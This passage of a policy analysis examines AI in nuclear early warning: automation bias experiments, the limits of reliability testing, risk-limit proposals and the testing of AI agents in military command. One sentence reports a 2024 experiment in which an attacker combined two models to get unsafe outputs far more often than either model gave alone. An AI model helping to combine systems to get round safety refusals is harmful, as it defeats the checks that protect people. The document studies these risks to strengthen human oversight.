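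The PIR Center's article is openly hostile to Petrov's fame, and Lata was writing more than 36 years after the event. But the point about further checks is sound, and Soviet plans at the time still relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. However, Forden and colleagues think the satellite warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, which seems to have been calling Petrov for more information. Petrov was probably not the last barrier to nuclear war, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the warning during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

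### Why one good decision proves little

The incident shows that a person can reject a machine's most confident output for good reasons, but not how often people would. Petrov put the odds that night at 50-50, and believed that his colleagues, who had been taught to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. Even if only one officer in five would have doubted the computer, there was a 20 per cent chance that such an officer would be on duty.

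His reasoning also assumed that the enemy would not begin an attack with only five missiles. A real attack that began that way, aimed at command posts, would have looked much the same on his screen, and an officer who dismissed it would have given the same reasons.

American officers responded differently to the faulty chip of June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timing from declassified records. On 3 June, three minutes after the first false display, NORAD reported that its sensors were clear. It judged the information false after 15 minutes, but officers still escalated to a threat assessment conference nine minutes later. On 6 June, when everybody knew that the system was producing errors, the Strategic Air Command again sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the warning conference ended.

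The post concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers had satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but still gave weight to a display of random numbers. Their checklists had no step for a display they did not trust, and they had trained to expect a Soviet attack at any minute. This criticism is slightly harsh on the bomber crews' commanders, because starting engines is a minor precaution, but the late escalation on 3 June is harder to defend.

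### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A radar crew watching for a nuclear attack would make an error of omission if it disregarded a faint track because the warning software had not flagged it.

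The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Both tendencies have contributed to deaths in conventional operations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and three people died. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In that paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

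Consistently accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review of earlier research, in which people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Missile-warning software that correctly classifies thousands of harmless launches would give officers reason to stop checking it.

### An experiment in nine countries

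Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

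After each answer, most participants received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. It came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested and trained. These participants could then keep or change their answer. Participants in a control condition received no advice and could not change their answer.

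| Participants who received AI advice | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|
| Least knowledge and experience of AI | 20% |
| Moderate knowledge and experience | 25% (the peak) |
| Most knowledge and experience | 16% |
| No practice rounds right | over 25% |
| All practice rounds right, AI still in testing | 16% |
| All practice rounds right, AI extensively tested | about 20% |

People who know almost nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it most, and those who know a lot are more selective, though the differences are fairly small. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern, shown in the first three rows, to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People with more confidence in their own ability, measured by their practice scores, changed their answers less. People who generally distrusted AI paid little attention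 to how well tested it was.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, and somebody who is nearly guessing should follow advice from a well-tested aid. Some changes corrected a wrong answer and others spoiled a right one. Among people with low practice scores, corrections rose from about 50 per cent of these changes for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helped people choose when to follow the aid, rather than just making them more or less trusting.

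Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds with AI advice. These rounds had both less time and a more obscured image, so the design does not separate the two effects. In some of them, a distinguishing feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice.

### Tests with military participants

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Since about half of the advice was right, the rates for wrong advice alone are about twice as high. After adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences, the estimates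 were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The cadets also responded more than the public to evidence of the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent respectively.

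According to the paper, both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are probably too high. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who started with the right answer and had no need to change it. The finding on wrong advice does not have this problem.

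The cadets did much better than the public in practice. They had more training in both AI and military decisions, so it is hard to know which kind of training made the difference. They were also volunteers who received a small course bonus. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". None of them was deciding about nuclear war, and the experiment did not test errors of omission.

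In a larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, according to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was widest when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

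The comparison measures whether people trust software more than colleagues. It is a weaker test of whether they trust either one too much, because a participant who approved every strike from both sources would show no difference in trust. In simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants made decisions about lethal force with an AI aid. The findings also point away from automation bias, suggesting that people may sometimes ignore the aid's data entirely.

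Evidence from real operations is disputed. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that mentions reports of Israeli operators approving suggestions from a targeting system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, the commanders who set that level influenced the error rate more than individual operators did.

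### Whether explanations expose errors

In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between software and human officers. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, explanations also led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. However, an explanation can make people more likely to agree with software without helping them notice its mistakes.

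Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares no explanation with two hypothetical kinds of explanation. One makes every recommendation more persuasive, and the other reveals weaknesses in the wrong ones.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 | 72 | 76 |
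| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| All recommendations accepted | 70 | 88 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct decisions in total | 70 | 76 | 92 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce aversion to the software. The persuasive kind raises the number of correct decisions from 70 to 76, because most recommendations are right, but people catch only four errors instead of ten. That trade-off might be good for maintenance schedules and terrible for warnings of nuclear attack. Either kind could narrow the gap in how people treat software and human advisers, so to tell them apart, an experiment has to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them people catch with and without an explanation.

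Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias and explainable AI, which found that the most effective designs prompted people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI, a group that could easily include a president's advisers.

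An explanation that accurately describes how a system reached its output can still mislead if the input is false, as when data from a simulated attack enters the live system. An officer who finds the explanation convincing will be more confident that the attack is real than one who saw only the alarm.

### Asking for the person's own judgement first

Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's can limit automation bias. Suppose software raises 100 false warnings, and an officer who looks at the sensor data alone would wrongly accept 10 of them. If the officer sees the software's answer first and adopts it without thought half the time, the number wrongly accepted rises to 55, which is those 50 plus 5 of the remaining 50.

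The aircraft experiments cannot show how well answering before seeing the advice works in practice, because all participants did so and there was no group that saw the advice first. Answering first may also have a drawback, because people can become attached to their first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in that answer.

In a warning centre, an officer could look at the satellite and radar displays and enter "attack", "no attack" or "unsure" before the software's combined assessment appears. If the two disagreed, staff would telephone the sensor crews. This procedure would use some of the few minutes available, and it is realistic only when the data are simple enough for a person to judge, which rules out a picture merged from hundreds of sensors.

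Planting occasional errors in training exercises might also help, since people seem to depend most on aids that are always right. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment so that false warnings could not reach live displays, as they did in 1979. Designers could show how well tested the software is for the kind of event on the screen. The cadets made good use of such information, but for a large missile attack, designers would have to show that the software has never been tested on a real one.

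### A leader with nothing else to go on

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin describes an extreme case, an entirely automated chain in which software processes the satellite and radar data and confidently recommends a course of action to the country's leader, who makes the decision. This technically keeps a human in the loop, as governments have promised to do, but the leader has no information except what the chain supplies. Lin adds that people often defer too much to computers, so the leader would struggle to judge whether the recommendation was reliable.

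The experiments give only mixed support to the point about deference, since some participants were too reluctant to follow a machine. Lin's argument does not depend on that point. A leader who accepts every recommendation provides no check, and one who rejects half of them by tossing a coin would stop half of the correct recommendations along with half of the false ones. Refusal works as a check only if the leader is more likely to refuse when the machine is wrong, which requires some information about when it is wrong.

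General knowledge can give a president some limited grounds for judging a warning. He or she may know that relations with the supposed attacker are calm, or that the reported attack makes no military sense. Petrov's main clue, the report of only five missiles, came from the faulty system and became useful only when he compared it with what he expected of an American attack. If the warning chain had reduced the same data to "attack, 97 per cent", he would not have seen the number of missiles.

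To make a real check, a person therefore needs at least other evidence, enough time to use it, the competence to interpret it, and the authority to refuse.

| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | Strategic Air Command's duty officer, June 1980 | Leader at the end of Lin's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | Operators who saw no missiles; expectations about an American attack | Direct satellite and radar data; a telephone line to NORAD | General knowledge only |
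| Time | No fixed limit, but strong pressure to report at once | Ordered crews to their aircraft within two minutes | A few minutes |
| Competence | Technical training and knowledge of the system's checks | Trained on the procedures and displays | Rarely uses the system |
| Authority to refuse | Instructions to rely on the computer | Could act alone, but had no procedure for distrusting a display | Complete |

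The leader, who has the most authority, is also the least able to use it well. Petrov was in nearly the opposite position. He had useful evidence, but his instructions discouraged him from using it.

Formal authority to reject a machine's advice is not enough if using it could damage an officer's career. Petrov received an official reprimand, nominally for mistakes in the logbook, and believed that investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. An officer who has seen this happen to a colleague may prefer to pass an alarm up the chain of command. Kahn and colleagues argue that if commanders order staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors are the organisation's fault, and training individuals to be more sceptical will not prevent them.

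The time available depends on the task as well as the person. Lin considers AI less risky for choosing targets in advance, when staff can examine its suggestions for weeks, than for choosing them during an attack. A rule that a human must approve the result could apply to both tasks, but it would be a much better check on targets chosen in advance.

### When people make the mistake

None of this shows that people would do better without software. The Vincennes crew had a correct identification and rejected it. Even Petrov recalled that he sat unable to move for several seconds. Officers on night shifts get tired, and a 3 a.m. warning may reach a president who has just woken up. A useful study would compare how the same person performs with and without a particular tool, but nobody has published one for nuclear warning.

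Better information could have ended some past alarms sooner. In June 1980, officers spent half an hour on the first incident. They might have spent much less if software had shown them, at the top of every screen, that the displays contradicted the sensors. The Soviet Union apparently responded to Petrov's false alarm by improving the information its officers received. According to Forden and colleagues, it began using an additional satellite in a different orbit the next year, so that at least one view of the American missile fields would always be free of reflections. Later officers did not have to be as perceptive as Petrov to recognise that kind of error.

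Lin also thinks people can bring wisdom, compassion and mercy to a decision about nuclear weapons, a role unrelated to accuracy. In an experiment on aircraft recognition, every rejection of correct advice counts as an error, but a president who refused to retaliate after a correct warning might have fully understood the advice.

Faster software might not give leaders more time to think. Kahn and colleagues write that in the war with Iran, the US military used its Maven system to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped it attack thousands of targets in a short period. Shereshevsky worries about this effect in general, and illustrates it with a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Armed forces often hold back partly because they cannot attack everything the law allows,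 and faster software weakens that limit. A nuclear warning centre has a different task, but it too could use the minutes saved to demand an earlier decision.

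## How much testing would be enough

Before a warning centre relies on new software, someone has to judge whether it fails rarely enough. A long test without failures is good evidence when the reliability requirement is modest. But in nuclear warning, the worst failures have to be so rare that confirming this by direct testing could take centuries.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that software fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a perfect record a 5 per cent chance is the solution of

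(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

According to the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. After 300 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

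| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Test needed with no failures | Test needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials | 4,700 trials |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000,000 trials | 3 million trials | 4.7 million trials |
| Fewer than 1 serious false alarm per century | 300 years | 470 years |

An aircraft maker could collect 300 years of flying experience in one year by using 300 aircraft, because they would fly in different weather with different pilots. This does not work for missile warning. If 300 copies of a program received data from the same satellites, they would all process the same reflections on the same days, so a year of running them would count as roughly one year of testing.

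Years without an attack also provide no evidence about how often a detector would miss one. Recorded missile tests provide some. A detector that recognises 300 of them in a row probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of similar missiles, but that result does not show how it would perform against a salvo of 200 missiles with its sensors jammed.

### Realistic trials and frequent updates

The bound holds only for the mix of situations in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that engineers have no method for converting a result from one environment to another. If 3 million failure-free trials include only 3,000 that resemble a crisis, the bound for a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and if they include none, the test provides no bound for a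 crisis.

Testing has to start again after each update, because even a small repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no upper limit to the damage that a bad repair might do. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time. If engineers retrain a warning model every year, the current version will never have run for more than a year, so even if it has raised no false alarms, its own record can never rule out a rate of nearly three a year. Leaving the model unchanged also causes a problem, because new missiles and satellites gradually make the old trials less relevant.

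Testing and repair also have diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

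### Why testing alone cannot reach the lowest failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long such tests would take for aircraft. They started from a common requirement, a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

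They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the rate at which repairs improve a program. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

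Both papers are about code written by people, but the argument about test time does not depend on how the software works internally, so it applies equally to a trained model.

Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. A system that gave one serious false alarm per century would fail about once in 900,000 hours, which they would class as only moderate reliability. Showing even that level of reliability would take 300 years of operation without a serious false alarm.

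Systems that rarely receive an input and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the aircraft standard drops to 1.3 years. Software that advises leaders in a crisis would run rarely enough to qualify. But testers also need to know the right answer for every input, and they don't know it when the question is what an adversary intends.

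Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A model that has run for ten years without a false alarm has an even chance of running another ten without one. An observer can be more optimistic only with other evidence. For example, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure must practically have expected that before the test.

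### Evidence beyond testing

Simulation makes long tests practical, since 3 million trials at a tenth of a second each take three and a half days. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have changed what is feasible, but they reply that the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the standard for a correct answer. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a simulator omits something that would make the software fail, no number of simulated trials can remove that chance. The doubt should be much larger for nuclear attacks, because the simulation's designers have to invent the enemy's behaviour.

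Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

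One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Say that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails only on a random tenth of those. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 1 input in a million, but they both fail on 1 in 10,000. Separate versions still help, though less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. A test is unlikely to reveal the difference at very low failure rates. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a hundred years pass without a joint failure, although the true rate is about 300 times higher than it would be if failures were independent.

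Formal proof can establish that a program follows its specification, for instance that it never issues an alert unless two modules agree. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof may contain mistakes and that it applies to a description of the world, which may be wrong. Formal proof is most useful for small, simple parts of a system. Nobody has a formal definition of hostile intention, or even a complete one of a rocket plume in a satellite image.

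A proved part can still protect against an unproved one. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby have analysed systems that combine a complex channel with a simple one that may have no faults. For example, a learned model might raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and a short rule-based check would have to confirm each alarm. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that the check has no faults, the chance of a false alarm passing both is at most 1 in 10,000 × 1 in 100, or 1 in a million per day. This calculation is easier to defend than multiplying two failure rates, because whether the check contains a fault does not depend on the day's data. "No faults" has to cover the specification too, since simulated data can get past a check that implements its specification correctly.

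Finally, engineers can combine test results with the developer's record and other prior evidence, which helps, but only modestly. If a company's last ten products all met a standard and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. The remaining chance of about 8 per cent that it will not is far higher than a target of 1 in a million.

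The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect, so none of this implies a fixed limit for all software. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who thought they had claimed a universal floor of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from a British defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) similarly finds that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

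### A number instead of a promise

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security because it doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk. They want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year, that would apply to whatever combination of people and software a state uses.

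Saltini and Pan take the regulation of American power reactors as their model. Early rules prescribed safety equipment without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this approach with the example of a skydiver, where a rule might require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but not specify whether a rip cord or an automatic device opens it. Saltini and Pan think such rules suit AI because the technology changes quickly and states will use it in different ways.

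To calculate the risk, analysts draw an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard that could stop it. Saltini and Pan use the example of software that invents threat data. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Assumed frequency or chance |
|---|---|
| Software invents threat data | Twice a year |
| Backup systems fail to correct the data | 1 in 100 |
| Operators fail to notice when they check the source data | 1 in 100 |
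| Leaders order a launch on the resulting recommendation | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying the four figures gives 2 in 10 million per year, twice the proposed limit. Analysts would repeat the calculation for every other initial error and add the results. If the total were too high, designers would have to remove a risky use of AI or strengthen a safeguard.

Each probability must account for earlier failures, because data that fool the backup systems may well fool the operators too. If operators miss such data half the time instead of once in a hundred, the result rises to 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit.

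Entering the upper bound from the rule of three at every step, as a precaution, can greatly exaggerate a risk when the bounds are multiplied together. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later calculations and recommends using all the available information. Officials relying on an exaggerated estimate might reject a new system in favour of an older, more dangerous one that nobody has assessed as strictly.

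### What reactor regulators have

Reactor regulators cannot test directly whether their benchmark is met either, since the rule of three would require 3 million years of reactor operation without a large release. They calculate the risk of a large release from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts that many similar reactors have used for decades. They also understand the physics of an overheating core, and they can inspect the equipment and refuse a licence.

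Weapons officials have much less evidence, because each country has one nuclear command system and keeps most of its incidents secret. In the event tree above, engineers could measure how often software invents data and how often backups catch it. Exercises would give a rough figure for the operators. The last row would be a guess, because no leader has faced a real launch recommendation from such software.

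Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, which is why reactor regulators still require several layers of protection. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even in civilian industries, expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

Another weakness of the proposed limit is that it covers only accidental launches, so a state could meet it with a system that never warned of anything. The always/never rule also requires a limit on missed attacks. Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, is hard to apply too. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an alarm system. A new model may produce fewer false alarms but miss more dangers, or change how operators respond, so there may be no simple answer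 to whether it makes things worse.

The limit is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to each state separately. If all nine nuclear-armed states exactly met it, their combined risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million per year, or about 1 in 11,000 over a century.

### Can an enemy's behaviour have a probability?

The example in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* has no branch for a deliberate enemy, although Saltini and Pan list cyberattacks among the risks. An analyst can always assign a probability to what an enemy will do, as a degree of belief. But there is hardly any record to check that probability against, and the enemy may respond to the system.

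A detector's failure rate, unlike a pump's, might rise because someone has studied its weaknesses. A failure on one in a million possible inputs may be negligible in ordinary use, but an enemy who can find and produce one of those inputs can make the detector fail every time.

Conditional claims are easier to defend. Engineers could test the claim that if an enemy jams a particular radar, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 in 10,000. Analysts would then give a range for the chance of jamming and check whether the conclusion changes within it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, along with worst cases, for uncertain computer failure rates in general. Analysts don't need to agree on how likely jamming is if the design is acceptable even when jamming is certain.

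Comparing the risks of two designs is also easier than calculating the absolute risk of either, because both face the same unknown enemy. The comparison fails if new software gives the enemy a new way to attack.

Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may decide that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of relying on human control. This seems right, and the event tree may well be more useful than the final number, because officials have to say which safeguard is supposed to catch each error, and whether two of them share a weakness, in order to build it.

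### Testing AI agents in military command

Testing is even harder for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions behind the practices and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them. The table uses their grouping of the assumptions and adds the ten narrower claims they propose.

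| Group | What ordinary testing assumes | How agents weaken it | Claims to establish instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Testers can define the relevant behaviour, the inputs and the connected systems in advance | An agent chooses its own sources and may acquire new tools | The agent has a limited role; testers can recognise bad steps behind a good answer; rules check high-consequence actions before they take effect |
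| Stability | Trials are repeatable, results stay valid until a declared change, and the goal is fixed | Memory changes behaviour without a software update | Testers can separate real change from normal variation; they can find its cause; corrections reach every affected part in time |
| Combination | Parts behave much the same once connected | Agents respond to one another's output, which nobody specified in advance | Evidence covers the whole assembly; testers can observe exchanges between agents; they can trace failures; they can detect new collective behaviour |
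| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Agents are opaque, changeable and fast | None yet, because this requires separate research on operators |

Instability undermines the rule of three, which assumes that every trial tests the same system. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences along with the observations, and the next officer cannot tell them apart. These stored inferences affect what the agent does next, even though the software version stays the same. The system can therefore change during a thousand trials without a declared update to show testers when to restart the count.

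In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, two models each complied with malicious requests less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately. An attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a military system, but it shows why approving each part separately is not enough.

Under the proposed approach, approval to use an agent is never final. Each piece of evidence expires under certain conditions, and a named person or office is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Engineers could keep a frozen copy of the originally approved agent, periodically run it on a sample of live inputs, and measure how far the working version has drifted from it.

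Some of these ideas come from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is suitable. Richard and colleagues doubt that this transfers easily, because military command is a "uniquely adversarial environment". They inferred the weaknesses from documents, without testing any agents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and many of the suggested methods are untried in military command.

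### Comparing assurance and readiness frameworks

Structured arguments of this kind, known as assurance cases, consist of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Kapusta and colleagues propose a process for the US Defense Department that centres on these cases. Developers first define the claims and plan the evidence, then test and improve the system until the responsible officials accept the case, and keep monitoring the system in use. The overall claim is that the system achieves its purpose within a defined scope and without unacceptable risk. Each organisation defines "unacceptable" for itself, so two programmes could follow the same steps and accept failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

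In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) start from technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. An AI model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore add five criteria: alignment with commanders' intent, confidence justified by tests, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A drone's image model trained only on summer pictures, for example, would rate low on data readiness for winter operations.

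| Proposal | What officials must show | Numerical limit | When they reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltini and Pan | The calculated risk of accidental launch is below an agreed limit | Yes, for example 1 in 10 million per year | No schedule |
| Kapusta and colleagues | An accepted assurance case for the whole system | Left to the organisation | Regularly, after major changes and when new risks appear |
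| Browne and Bailey | A minimum standard on five criteria | Mainly judgement, with some measured error rates | When monitoring reveals a new failure |
| Richard and colleagues | Evidence for separate, narrow claims | Left to the authority that approves use | When the evidence expires |

These proposals largely complement each other. A numerical limit defines what an assurance case has to prove, and the assurance case shows where the numbers came from. An expiry rule prevents officials from relying on a calculation made before the system changed.

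Any of these standards would be hard to meet when data is missing. Browne and Bailey would let commanders use a system that only partly meets one criterion if the need is urgent and they record the shortfall. If a drone's data lacks winter pictures, someone can collect them later. Software that assesses a nuclear attack would have the same low data rating every year, so a temporary exception could easily become permanent.

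## Safeguards in design, procedure and nuclear posture

Even if no test can show that software will interpret a nuclear attack correctly, governments can choose where to use it, limit the damage from its errors and give people more time to notice them. There are many ideas for doing this, but most are untried. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project will test specific safeguards in tabletop exercises. Its project description calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot".

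### Choosing tasks

Short of a moratorium, the simplest safeguard is to use AI only where its mistakes are tolerable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky, and the table applies them to three tasks. Lin gives maintenance as an example of low stakes and judging intent as an example of a task without a clear right answer, but most of the table's other entries are inferences.

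| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Launch detection | Advice on an enemy's intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes, for aircraft and machinery | Partly, in spotting fires from space | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Days or weeks | A minute or two | Minutes in an alert, days in a slow crisis |
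| There is a clear right answer to check against | Yes, engineers can inspect the part | Yes for launches, no for a large attack | No |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Only if officers still receive the sensor data | Only if analysts still write their own assessments |
| Something can limit the damage of a failure | Inspections and spare parts | Radar and other independent checks | Very little, once a leader has acted |

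Lin says no common scale can combine the six conditions, and suggests looking at how many of them a use meets. A count could mislead, because one very bad entry may outweigh five good ones. For launch detection, the table shows that the last two conditions depend on how the system is built. Engineers can make the same task much safer by keeping the sensor data and the radar check separate from the model.

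The risk depends on the type of software as well as the task. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, but they meant rule-based programs that merge data. Hays puts threat assessment by opaque models in his highest risk class. He rates automatic rerouting of messages as a medium risk because a new route might leave out someone who should take part in the decision.

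Restricting AI to selected tasks mainly addresses the lack of data, since it confines models to work for which good examples exist. But it leaves leaders without AI's help on the judgements they find hardest. A tool introduced for a safe task can also end up being used for a dangerous one. For example, a model might rank satellite images so that analysts see the most interesting ones first. During a crisis, that ranking might determine which images reach the president's conference, although nobody has changed the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) calls for "firebreaks" that would prevent a support tool from moving to a more sensitive function without a new review, tests and authorisation. Such a move is hard to notice, because officers under pressure will use whatever is on their screens.

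### Readable rules and models that abstain

For the most critical functions, governments could insist on software whose rules people can read. This would address explainability directly and also help with predictability, because engineers can work out what the rules would do in situations that nobody has recorded. Such software would probably be less sensitive, and may miss a faint, manoeuvring glide vehicle that a trained model would detect. As a compromise, readable rules could check a trained model's alarms, as in Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel design. The rules would not protect against false input like that of 1979.

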